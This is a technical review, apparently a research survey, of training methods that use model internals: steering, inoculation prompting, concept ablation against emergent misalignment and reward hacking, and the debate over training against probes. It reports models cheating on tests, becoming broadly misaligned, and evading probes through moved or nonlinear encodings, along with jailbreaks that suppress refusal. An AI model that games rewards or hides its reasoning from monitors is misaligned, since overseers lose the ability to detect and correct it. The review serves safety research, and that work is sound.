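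The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusal than on hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had made the models refuse less, and that steering mostly counteracted this. The vector may also contain a component related to refusal, as in the (3, 1) example. This side effect was beneficial, but with the sycophancy vector, Llama became slightly more compliant. Results on other safety tests sometimes moved in the opposite direction from those on HarmBench. On XSTest, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 59% of unsafe prompts under sycophancy steering, up from 42%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise.

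Traits also fell much less in Tang and colleagues' experiments than in Chen and Arditi's. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues steered at a single layer, as Grant and colleagues did, while Chen and Arditi steered at every layer. The training data differed too, and nobody has compared the two set-ups on the same data.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also supply the trait with a prompt instead of a steering vector. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "give a malicious answer" to the training prompts and leaves it out at deployment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) describes this as a way to learn selectively from data with both good and bad features. The method requires no access to the model's internals.

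Grant and colleagues compared the two methods at strengths where each blocked about half of the harmless capitals habit. They set the strength of inoculation by drawing each example's instruction at random from a set of three. On the extreme evil data, the model scored 31.6 with inoculation and 33.3 with preventative steering. Milder data raised the score to 34.3 without either method, but both methods kept it at 2 or below.

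The methods differed more when the model already had the trait. Preventative steering lowered the already evil model's score by 61 points, while inoculation lowered it by only 0.7. Using one fixed instruction helped somewhat, lowering a mildly evil model's score of 34.3 by an average of 8.7 points, but preventative steering lowered that score to 2.1.

Inoculation also fits the intuitive explanation better than steering does. The instruction made the evil training texts easier to predict and brought the gradient along the evil direction close to zero. The steering vector, at a strength of 2, made the texts harder to predict and reversed the gradient. But deleting the gradient's component along that direction left inoculation just as effective, so its protection must also come from something else.

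Whether inoculation or preventative steering better prevents a trait depends on the model and the trait. On Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 0.9 after inoculation and 55.8 after preventative steering. For hallucination on Qwen3-4B, steering barely lowered the score (98.5, against 99.2 without protection), while inoculation reduced it to 56.3. Developers who want to keep a model from acquiring a trait have reason to try the inoculation prompt first, since it is easier to set up. Preventative steering has the clearer advantage when the model already has the trait.

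Both methods may partly hide a trait instead of preventing it. When Grant and colleagues tested the protected models with a different system prompt from the one used in training, most of the remaining evil behavior disappeared. This suggests that the trait depended on the training context, so tests with other prompts could miss it.

### Reinforcement learning

The evidence for preventative steering comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the answers are fixed. *Steering RL Training* noted in 2025 that researchers had studied such interventions less in reinforcement learning, and later reinforcement learning experiments have mostly used steering vectors for other purposes.

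The argument does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because the steered policy generates its own training data. Suppose a coding policy rarely cheats, and adding a cheating vector makes all four of its rollouts cheat and pass. Every reward is 1, so every advantage is zero, and GRPO reinforces neither cheating nor honest solutions. If a weaker vector makes only two of the four cheat and the honest attempts fail, each cheating rollout gets an advantage of +1, and GRPO reinforces cheating more than it would have without the vector.

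Inoculation prompting faces the same difficulty, and its results in reinforcement learning vary. *Steering RL Training* used system prompts that described the reward hack as acceptable, then removed them for testing. Some runs rarely hacked afterwards, but others had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced coding performance the most. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports better results for a different goal, preventing broader misalignment. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment low even when the test prompts included extra instructions, and the policy's gains in following instructions persisted without the inoculation text.

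Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, use a steering vector in GRPO for the opposite purpose, to instil a trait. For each prompt, the policy writes several rollouts with different multiples of the vector, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward for rollout i is

rᵢ = task reward + α · βᵢ

where βᵢ is the multiple used and α sets how much the trait counts. The trainer then removes the vector and updates the unsteered policy to make the best rollouts more likely. In preventative steering, the vector is present when the trainer computes the gradient, so the weights need not produce the trait. In VSPO it is absent at that point, so the weights have to learn to produce what the vector produced.

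VSPO helps when the policy almost never shows the wanted behaviour without steering, which leaves ordinary GRPO with little to reinforce. On prompts that pressed it to accept a wrong answer, Qwen3-4B answered 23.6% of questions correctly before training and 64.2% after VSPO with a vector for independent reasoning. On a general knowledge test, VSPO raised a score for expert-style explanation from 26.3 to 64.3, while adding a reward for that style instead gave a score of 30.6. The trait part of VSPO's reward depends only on the multiple of the vector added, not on the text, so a response would still earn the bonus if the vector failed to produce the trait.

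Chen, Vyas and colleagues' version for reinforcement learning uses the vector to adjust advantages instead of adding it to activations. They measure how far each wrong rollout lies along a direction that separates correct from wrong answers, standardise this score within the group and add a tenth of it to the rollout's advantage. The policy can then still learn from a group in which every answer is wrong. The small weight keeps noise in these groups from producing full-sized advantages. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on school maths rose from 81.8% to 84.5%, but there was no consistent gain on programming.

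### Steering only at generation

A developer can steer a model whenever it runs, without changing its weights. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, did this with Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with corrupted tests that the model could pass only by cheating. None of their interventions acts while the model trains. They optimized some of the vectors with gradient descent to make honest sentences more likely and cheating ones less likely, but kept the model's own weights frozen.

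They compared activation addition, the ordinary way of applying a steering vector, with activation capping, which changes only tokens whose projection p = h·v onto a direction v of length 1 exceeds a threshold τ:

h → h − max(0, p − τ)·v

Capping at τ = −8 moves a token at −3 to −8 and leaves a token at −10 unchanged. Adding −6 moves them to −9 and −16. Both operations apply to every token of the model's reasoning, though capping often changes nothing.

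| Intervention | Cheated on impossible tasks | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the uncorrupted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Rules against cheating in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Difference of means, addition of −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Difference of means, cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Difference of means, cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Difference of means, cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
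| Optimised vector, addition of 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Optimised vector, cap at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |

Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so the rise from 75% to 82% could easily be chance. The fall in cheating is clear, but a simple prompt reduced cheating nearly as much. The argument for steering is that a prompt is easier to override. When Meek and colleagues added a user instruction to ignore any rule that prevented the model from passing the tests, the prompt lost most of its benefit. They did not report testing the steered model with the same instruction.

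The directions from coding also reduced cheating on 309 written tasks unrelated to code, though less completely. The difference of means lowered the cheating rate from 42% to 28%. A newly optimised vector lowered it to 6%, but the share of useless answers rose from 4% to 11%.

Steering at generation does not change the weights, so the model cannot learn to evade the steering direction. But the developer has to keep steering the model for as long as it is in use, and steering at generation does not fix a flawed training reward.

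### Learning the vector itself

In all the methods so far, the developer chooses a concept and then finds a direction for it. Reinforcement learning can also produce a vector directly. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) add a vector initialised to zero at each layer, freeze every other weight and train only these vectors on maths problems. The vectors stay in place after training because they contain everything the model learned from it. This approach can match the accuracy of training all the weights.

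Such a vector need not represent any concept people would recognise. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained one vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, produced about three quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy.

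## Removing concept directions during training

A developer can also delete an unwanted concept from the activations during training, so that the model has to fit the data without using it. Casademunt and colleagues introduced one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. The finished model runs without the ablation.

### The projection and its gradient

For a concept direction v of length 1, ablation replaces each activation at a chosen layer with

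h′ = h − (v·h)v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5). Then v·h = 7, and the new activation is (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along the concept direction.

To remove several directions, a developer subtracts the part along each one:

h′ = h − (v₁·h)v₁ − (v₂·h)v₂ − …

Subtracting an activation's component along each concept direction separately works only if the directions are perpendicular. For example, subtracting the components of (5, 5) along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) separately gives (−4.2, −0.6). The correct result is (0, 0), because the two directions span the whole plane. Concept directions usually aren't perpendicular, so the developer first replaces them with perpendicular ones that span the same space.

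The backward pass applies the same projection to the gradient. If the loss has gradient g with respect to h′, its gradient with respect to h is g − (v·g)v, which has no component along v. The earlier layers therefore receive no gradient signal to increase or decrease the concept along this direction.

The later layers cannot learn to use the direction at that layer either. For a readout q·h′, the gradient with respect to q is the error times h′, which has no component along v, so q·v keeps its starting value throughout training. Fel and colleagues note that this starting value matters again once the developer drops the projection. Ablation can keep a well-behaved model from learning a new use of a concept, but it does not remove an existing use.

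### How the concept can come back

The model can still learn to represent the concept along another direction. Suppose u is the unwanted concept and c is a legitimate one, each independently 1 or −1. The activation is (u, c), and a readout with weights (0.5, 1) gives the correct output, c + 0.5u. Ablating the first entry leaves (0, c), so the readout gives c, which is off by 0.5u.

This error correlates with u, so gradient descent makes the earlier layers write u into the second entry, which the readout still uses. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes that entry from c to c + 0.05u. If the readout stays fixed, training ends at c + 0.5u, and the model uses the concept as much as before. When the projection is then removed, the readout receives (u, c + 0.5u) and outputs c + u, so the model relies on u twice as much as it did at the start.

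Fel and colleagues derive the growth rate of the new encoding in a two-layer linear model. The rate is proportional to how strongly the readout uses the remaining directions and to how much the concept would help reduce the remaining error. In a deeper network, every layer before the ablation gets a training signal to rebuild the concept, and layers after it can recompute the concept from related information that the projection did not remove.

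If the correct output were simply c, ablating u would leave no error, and nothing would push the model to rebuild u.

### The easiest path for gradient descent

Nanda's argument in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* also applies to removing concept directions. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest path, so an intervention only has to be harder to get around than the intended solution is to learn, provided that such a solution exists. Nanda, who worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, writes that this "seems to somewhat work" for that method.

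Goodfire's advice not to fight backpropagation is based on the same idea. The host of *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with two of the company's founders, summarises the advice as saying that developers should change what is easiest to learn instead of blocking one route to a solution that the loss still favours.

Ablation follows this advice on some tasks but not others. In the example with output c + 0.5u, it works against backpropagation because only u can remove the error. When the training data also allow a solution without the concept, ablation makes that solution easier to learn relative to one that uses the concept.

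### Emergent misalignment

The main test case for ablation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly harmful data makes it misbehave on other subjects too. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. Evans (2025) reports in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the original work, that the effect also occurs in reasoning models and in models not trained on human preferences.

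This is a good test of the easiest-path argument because a model could fit the data by learning only to write insecure code.

Casademunt and colleagues looked for unwanted directions with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most, and with sparse autoencoders, which supply a dictionary of candidate features. Neither method needs labelled examples of misalignment, and both can reveal concepts that the developer had not thought of. However, a person or a language model has to interpret the candidates and choose which are unwanted, and a wrong interpretation can lead them to remove something the model needs.

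With directions from principal components, the method reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B, according to the summary in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026). Both figures come from models running without the ablation.

Drake and Eberstadt tested a simpler version on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. They took a single direction from the difference between misaligned and ordinary answers, and ablated it in a band of late layers while training on insecure code. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. With the ablation switched off for testing, 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% for a control trained with a random direction ablated. Over three seeds, the ranges were 0.8–2.0% and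 5.1–10.0%. The model still wrote insecure code about as often as the control (8.0%, against 10.4%).

Inoculation prompting worked better in the same setting. Presenting the insecure code as a legitimate exercise the user had requested reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero, and the result held in two more seeds.

### Is the narrow solution easy to reach?

Models seem able to learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B instead of using LoRA, the model learned the task but gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% after LoRA.

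They also measured how moving activations along the misalignment direction changed the training loss. At the start, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code and about zero along a random direction, so moving towards misalignment made the training texts easier to predict. After full fine-tuning the slope was only −0.004, apparently because the model had learned to fit the data in another way and moving in this direction no longer helped. But the starting slope was also −0.37 on secure code, so much of the initial effect was unrelated to security flaws.

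*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that the difference arises because LoRA has limited room to build features for a new task and instead amplifies a misaligned persona that the model already contains. On this account, ablation removes that easier option and forces the model to build the narrow solution.

The narrow solution may still be hard to find without such an intervention. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried to find it by changing the learning schedule on one narrow dataset. None of the strong runs had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

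### When the harmful task is itself the concept

Bad advice is a harder case than insecure code because the training answers are openly harmful. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on such data with LoRA and projected out a "persona subspace", a small set of directions taken from the original model. To find these directions, Nadaf ran the model on identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

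| What Nadaf removed | Misaligned answers, without → with the removal | How well the model learned the narrow task, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace, from activations during training | 27.7% → 0.0% | 0.90 → 0.00 |
| Random subspace of the same size, from activations during training | 27.7% → 27.5% | Not given |
| Persona subspace, from weight gradients during training | 26.7% → 26.6% | 0.90 → 0.82 |
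| Persona subspace, from activations only when the trained model generates text | 36% fewer | No training |

Ablation during training prevented all broad misalignment, but it also kept the model from learning to give bad advice in the training domain. The model could still learn other things, since fine-tuning on harmless data worked fully under the same projection. The most likely explanation is that giving reckless advice about one subject is already part of the reckless persona, so removing the persona also prevents the model from learning to give that advice.

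The easiest-path argument does not fully explain this result. With no good alternative, training should have pushed the model strongly to rebuild the persona along other directions, but the model failed to learn the task. LoRA may have been too limited, or the run too short, to rebuild the persona. The argument is about which solution gradient descent tends to reach, and a short run may not reach any solution.

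The random control is also weaker than it looks. It removes as many directions as the concept ablation does, but probably a much smaller share of each activation. Nadaf did not test a random subspace that accounts for an equally large share.

Projecting the same subspace out of the weight gradients had no effect. This stops the trained matrices from learning to write along the subspace, but the model can still use what it already writes there. Changes in earlier layers can also make the unchanged parts of later matrices write more of it. Similarly, when Grant and colleagues deleted the gradient along an "evil" direction, the model still became evil. In both experiments the concept stayed available in the forward pass, and removing it there appears to matter more than blocking the gradient.

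Drake and Eberstadt warn that removing a misalignment direction during training can increase misalignment when the data is openly harmful. They trained all the weights of two models on bad medical advice while subtracting a misalignment vector from the activations. Subtracting the vector raised the rate of misaligned answers from 19% to 28% on the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% on the 7-billion-parameter one, averaged over three seeds each. Subtracting random vectors lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

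That experiment subtracted a fixed vector instead of ablating the direction, which amounts to preventative steering with the sign reversed. If the data fit best at a trait strength of 3 and the vector contributes −3, the weights learn a strength of 6, and all of it appears when the vector is removed. Ablation sends no gradient along the direction, so the weights cannot compensate in this way. Nadaf also treats the two as different operations, and reports that broad misalignment fell when Drake and Eberstadt used ablation on two other model sizes, with a different fine-tuning method from Nadaf's.

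### Misleading correlations

Ablation can also help when an irrelevant feature happens to predict the right answer in the training data. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tested this on ClinicalBERT, a small language model for medical notes, using sparse-autoencoder features. Blocking features related to artefacts in the notes improved predictions of which patients would die. Blocking the same number of features related to mortality made the predictions worse, so the benefit depended on which features were blocked.

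In the bird experiment from the section on reliance penalties, the misleading feature was the background. When Fel and colleagues froze the image model's encoder and trained only a readout, ablating the background direction worked about as well as penalising reliance on it. A frozen encoder cannot learn to represent the background elsewhere. When they also trained the encoder and intervened at an intermediate layer, ablation gave lower accuracy on the hardest group than the penalties did.

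The choice of direction also matters. In the toy example with false claims at (2 + n, n) and true ones at (n, n), the best probe uses the direction (1, −1). Projecting out that direction moves false claims to (1 + n, 1 + n) and leaves true ones at (n, n). The averages still differ, so a new linear probe can partly recover the concept. Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), removes all trace of the concept because it moves both groups to (0, n).

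### LEACE and what it leaves behind

Projecting out the difference of means can remove more than the concept. In the toy example it also deletes n from the first entry, although n has nothing to do with truth. LEACE, a method from Belrose and colleagues (2023), removes every linear trace of a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. It uses two directions:

h′ = h − (g·(h − m))d

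Here m is the average activation, d is the difference of means and g is the direction of the best linear probe, scaled so that g·d = 1. The probe determines how much to subtract along d.

In the toy example, d = (2, 0), g = (0.5, −0.5) and, if n averages zero, m = (1, 0). The value of g·(h − m) is 0.5 for a false claim, so LEACE subtracts (1, 0), and −0.5 for a true claim, so LEACE adds (1, 0). Both kinds of claim end up at (1 + n, n), with n unchanged in both entries.

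After LEACE, the average activation is the same with and without the concept, so no linear probe can do better than guessing, though a nonlinear probe sometimes can. For example, if the activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for land backgrounds and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for water backgrounds, both groups average (0, 0), but multiplying the two entries gives 1 for land and −1 for water.

Fel and colleagues found a code of this general kind in the bird model when they applied LEACE at the ninth layer during training. A refitted linear probe there detected the background with an AUC of 0.59, while a small neural network still exceeded 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again, because the layers in between had turned the nonlinear code back into a linear one. After ablation at the model's last layer, both kinds of probe failed. No later layers could decode a hidden code, and the model seems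 to have lost the information.

A developer might try to track the direction as the model changes by finding it again at regular intervals. Fel and colleagues varied the interval in a small simulated network.

- **Every 20 steps or more:** the model rebuilt a linear encoding between updates. The rebuilt concept shared directions with the legitimate features, so each new ablation damaged both. Accuracy fell to about 50%, although the network could have reached 65% without the concept.
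- **Every 10 steps or fewer:** linear probes found almost nothing, but the model learned to use a nonlinear code. Its accuracy after each new ablation was 80%, nearly the best possible with full use of the concept.

Frequent updates therefore made the ablation appear successful when measured with a linear probe, even though the model still used the concept. This result comes from a single run of a toy network whose task rewarded using the concept throughout training. A language model that can learn its task without the concept is under less training pressure to encode it in a form that a linear probe misses.

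### Refusal directions and adversarial training

An older use of ablation relies on the model rebuilding what the developer removes. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) wanted models to refuse harmful requests even under attack. They compared activations for harmful requests before and after four kinds of jailbreak. All four moved the activations against the refusal direction, which is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. Restoring the activations' component along this direction to its usual value disabled nearly all the attacks.

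Ablation therefore imitates an attack, and costs far less than searching for one. During training, Yu and colleagues remove the refusal direction from harmful requests and train the model to refuse anyway. They put back the average value for harmless requests instead of leaving zero, because setting the direction to zero noticeably damaged performance in early tests:

h′ = h − (r·h)r + (average of r·h over harmless requests)r

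where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. They recompute r throughout training. The model has to find other evidence that a request is harmful, and three models became much more resistant to a range of attacks.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) ablates the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. Ablating too rarely left the model vulnerable, while ablating too often made it refuse harmless requests. Keeping the direction fixed gave a better balance than recomputing it as training went on. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) works in rounds. Each round finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, then trains the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones removed. The model forms a new refusal direction each time.

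These results show that language models can rebuild a concept in new directions when lowering the loss requires it. The developer wants this here, because the loss directly rewards refusal, but with an unwanted concept the same process would undo the ablation's effect.

### Reinforcement learning

Researchers have published very little on ablation during reinforcement learning. Fel and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments put concept scores in the reward instead. Wu and Tang provide the closest evidence. They found that removing a shortcut direction while the model generated text suppressed reward hacking less reliably than penalising rollouts for activity along that direction.

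Ablation will probably be harder to use in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Ablating a cheating direction should make cheating rarer, so training has less of it to reinforce. But a rollout that cheats in another way still earns the full reward. If one of four rollouts does so and the other three fail without cheating, its advantage is +1.73, and GRPO makes that way of cheating more likely. Turning the ablation off at deployment adds another risk, because training never discouraged cheating through the original direction.

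## Whether the concept can still be read after training, and when the practice is justified

When a probe detects less cheating after a model is trained against it, either the model is cheating less or the probe has become worse at detecting cheating. In most of the experiments so far, researchers could tell which, because they had hidden tests, exact checkers or a larger model to grade the answers. Developers may have no such check for the properties they care about most, such as a model's reasons for behaving well. The case against training on internals starts from this lack of an independent check.

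### The objection, premise by premise

Its first premise is that training against a detector rewards a model both for behaving better and for misbehaving in ways the detector misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes the passage with approval.

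Suppose a developer trains 100 models and 50 of them cheat. A probe flags 40 of the cheating models and none of the honest ones. If the developer uses the probe only as a check and discards the models it flags, 60 models pass, and 10 of those (17%) cheat. Suppose instead that the developer trains the 40 flagged models until the probe stops flagging them. If half become honest and half learn to cheat undetected, all 100 models pass and 30 of them cheat. Fewer models cheat than the original 50, but a model that passes is more likely to cheat (30% rather than 17%), and the probe can't detect any of the 30.

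If nine in ten of the flagged models become honest, only 14 of the 100 cheat, and training does better than discarding. In this example, the two options break even when about one in six flagged models hides its cheating. The premise is true whatever that fraction is, but whether it is a reason to avoid the practice depends on the fraction, which only experiments can measure.

The second premise is that internals may be the last independent check. A commenter on Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought that led to it, and the activations behind that, but has nothing further upstream to check after training on the activations.

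Checks such as reading the chain of thought also seem to be getting weaker. Reading the chain of thought works only if training puts no pressure on it, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests show a weakening in several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable. In Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), probes caught reward hacks that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed.

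Unlearning, which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge, illustrates the value of an internal check that was not used in training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons in public models that score badly on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge after unlearning. The test scores alone would have suggested success, but they found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

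Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, concludes from these premises that developers should train only on a model's final output. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who trains on the technique used to analyse how the model works is "training the AI to obfuscate its thinking" and loses the ability to notice misbehaviour when it matters most.

Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, which studied reasoning text rather than activations. GPT-4o monitored the reasoning of a more capable model during the latter's training, and the team used what it flagged to fix bugs in the training environment. So a developer can act on a detector's findings without putting its score in the reward.

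Adjusting rewards or settings in response to observed hacks still applies some pressure, as Fel and colleagues point out, because it also selects for models whose hacks nobody observes. But the pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning. A developer who runs training eight times and keeps the run with the fewest alarms chooses among eight models, while a reinforcement learning run of the size Wong and colleagues used chooses among 100,000 rollouts.

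### Where a concept can go

Fel and colleagues studied what happens to a concept when training acts on its direction. They call the result circumvention rather than the usual word, obfuscation, because gradient descent makes whatever changes lower the loss and has no intention of concealing anything.

The concept can move to another direction. In an analysis of a linear model, the new encoding first appears along a direction that later layers already use for legitimate features, so the two are mixed together until longer training separates them. A new linear probe can find the concept in its new direction.

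A concept's direction can rotate a lot without breaking the old probe. Suppose the difference of means between harmful and safe texts is (2, 0), and the probe uses only the first entry. If training changes the difference to (2, 2.4), the direction has turned by about 50 degrees, but the gap the probe measures is still 2. Something similar happened on Mistral, where training with the frozen-copy reward turned the difference of means for harmfulness by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUC only fell from 0.87 to 0.84.

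The concept can also disappear from a layer. This seems to have happened in the bird model trained with the gradient × input penalty, where even a new nonlinear probe failed to detect the background at the last layer. That probe could compute more than the model's own readout, so the readout probably couldn't use the background either. This is the best possible result for fairness, but it's acceptable for monitoring only if the behaviour has disappeared too.

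Finally, the concept can become impossible to read linearly but remain encoded nonlinearly. Ordinary network layers produce such encodings without special training. Let *a* be a legitimate feature, either 2 or −2, and let *b* be the unwanted concept, 1 when present and −1 when absent, with all four combinations equally common. One unit computes ReLU(*a* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit's average output is 1.5 when the concept is present and 0.5 when it is absent. A linear erasure step that subtracts *b*/2 makes the two averages equal.

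| *a* | b | ReLU(a + b) | Value after erasure, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average of u is now 1 whether or not the concept is present. A linear probe that uses *a* and u has an AUC of exactly 0.5, whatever its weights. But the concept still raises u by 1 when *a* is 2 and lowers it by 1 when *a* is −2. The product a · (u − 1 − a/2) is therefore 1 whenever the concept is present and −1 whenever it is absent, so a probe that can multiply its inputs recovers the concept perfectly.

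The simulated network from the section on ablation learned a code of this type when the researchers updated the erased direction at least every ten steps. A linear probe then explained at most 1.4% of the variation in the concept, while a small neural network explained 99%. Most of the code was already there just after the first erasure, when a small network could explain 98%. The repeated updates strengthened the code and trained the layer above to decode it.

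A probe may find a trace of the concept that the model doesn't use. A linear readout gains nothing from a nonlinear code, because on average the code is unrelated to the concept. When Fel and colleagues removed the layer above the erasure, a small network could still read the concept, but the model's accuracy fell to chance because it had no way left to decode it. Building a decoder also takes time, so the nonlinear route developed more slowly than the linear one.

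### Five levels of monitoring

"The concept is still readable" can therefore mean several things, depending on how much of the original monitor a developer is willing to replace. Fel and colleagues arrange the possibilities in five levels:

1. the original probe, unchanged
2. a new linear probe at the same layer
3. a new nonlinear probe at the same layer
4. a new probe at another layer of the same model
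5. a different model, which reads the input or the output

If the original probe fails and a new linear one works, the concept has moved. If only a nonlinear probe works, the concept is encoded in something like the product code above, and a linear probe a layer or two later may still find it. Success at the fifth level is not evidence about the trained model's activations. This level includes a language model that grades answers and also a probe on a frozen copy of the starting model, since that probe reads only the text that the policy wrote.

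In the harmfulness experiments, the concept moved but did not become nonlinear. Attaching the score damaged the original probe within 50 updates, but a new linear probe at the same layer still had an AUC of 0.84–0.86. In the longer runs, a nonlinear probe added only 0.02–0.04 to the AUC, about as much as it added in a model trained without any harm penalty.

Switching to an original probe at another layer would not have helped. The penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards, because the gradient passes through all the earlier layers. Training against a probe at one layer may therefore also make a reserve probe at another layer less accurate.

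### What the original and refitted probes could still read

| Form of training | Experiment | Original probe | New linear probe after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached reward, frozen copy as reader | Goodfire, false claims | Recall 0.62 → 0.61 | – |
| Detached reward, frozen copy as reader | Fel and colleagues, harmful answers, Mistral | AUC 0.87 → 0.84 | – |
| Detached reward, current policy or a larger frozen model as reader | Fel and colleagues, Countdown | Balanced accuracy 0.98 → 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
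| Detached reward, current policy as reader | Wong and colleagues, one run with a very sensitive probe | Share of a fixed set of hacks caught 89% → 48% | – |
| Attached score | Fel and colleagues, Countdown | Balanced accuracy 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Attached score, 50 updates | Fel and colleagues, harmful answers | AUC 0.87 → 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Attached score, 400 updates | Fel and colleagues, harmful answers, Mistral | AUC 0.87 → 0.30 | 0.83–0.87, depending on the layer |
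| Attached score in supervised fine-tuning | Wehner and Fritz, one probe | AUC 0.94, against 0.97 without the penalty | 0.97 |
| Probe-made labels for DPO | Wehner and Fritz, one probe | AUC 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Reliance penalty | Fel and colleagues, sycophancy | AUC 0.98 → 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Linear erasure with LEACE | Fel and colleagues, birds, ninth layer | AUC 0.44 after training | 0.59 (nonlinear probe above 0.98) |

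The clearest contrast is between attached and detached scores. Attaching the score badly damaged the original probe in both of the reinforcement learning settings where researchers varied little else. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitors also stopped flagging hacks after being added to the loss, although the monitors' scores still ranked hacks above other text. A detached score usually left the original probe working. Most of the exceptions come from Wong and colleagues, whose probes read the current policy over much longer runs.

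A refitted linear probe worked after every kind of training for which the table gives a figure, except erasure. That is a better result than the objection suggests. Losing the original probe can still do harm, because a developer who uses it as a monitor will see low scores and no warning that anything has changed until someone fits a new probe and compares the two.

Preventative steering is not in the table because its main experiments measured traits in the model's text. The closest thing to a warning is a behavioural result from Grant and colleagues, whose protected models lost most of their remaining evil behaviour under a different system prompt. Tests of such models therefore have to include the prompts used in training.

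These tests are in some ways easier than the situation that worries critics. In the Countdown and harmfulness experiments, each trained model processed a fixed set of texts that it had not written. A good score therefore means that the model's activations still indicate when a text it is given contains cheating or harm. It does not show whether they would also reveal the model's own plans, and once a policy has stopped cheating, there are no examples of its cheating to test. Goodfire and Jiang et al. both tested their probes on text the trained policy wrote and got good results, but the probes were detecting false claims and cheating code, which are visible in the text.

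Refitting a probe also requires labels. A developer can reuse the old labels for harmful answers, but there are none for deception that nobody has recognised, so the second and third levels of monitoring can't be used for it.

Holding back a second probe for the same concept gives less protection than one might expect. In Wehner and Fritz's supervised runs, probes not used in training ended up about as accurate as those that were. When the loss included one probe, both kinds were slightly less accurate than a newly fitted probe. Researchers who tried to defeat probes have also had some success, so the mostly good results here depend on training that gave the model an acceptable alternative.

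### Behaviour is a proxy too

Nanda calls the objection to training on interpretability signals an "isolated demand for rigor", since all training optimises some measurable proxy for good behaviour. By convention, developers consider this fine for a model's answers, bad for its chain of thought, and too much trouble for its activations. Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on answers but forbid it on activations. Whether the practice is justified depends on which interpretability tools stop working under which kinds of training.

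A commenter replied that the objection is about keeping some detector that training has not touched, and does not depend on internals being special. Developers who train on behaviour can still use internals as that detector. If they train on internals instead and then see no misbehaviour, they have to consider that training may simply have made the internals harder to read.

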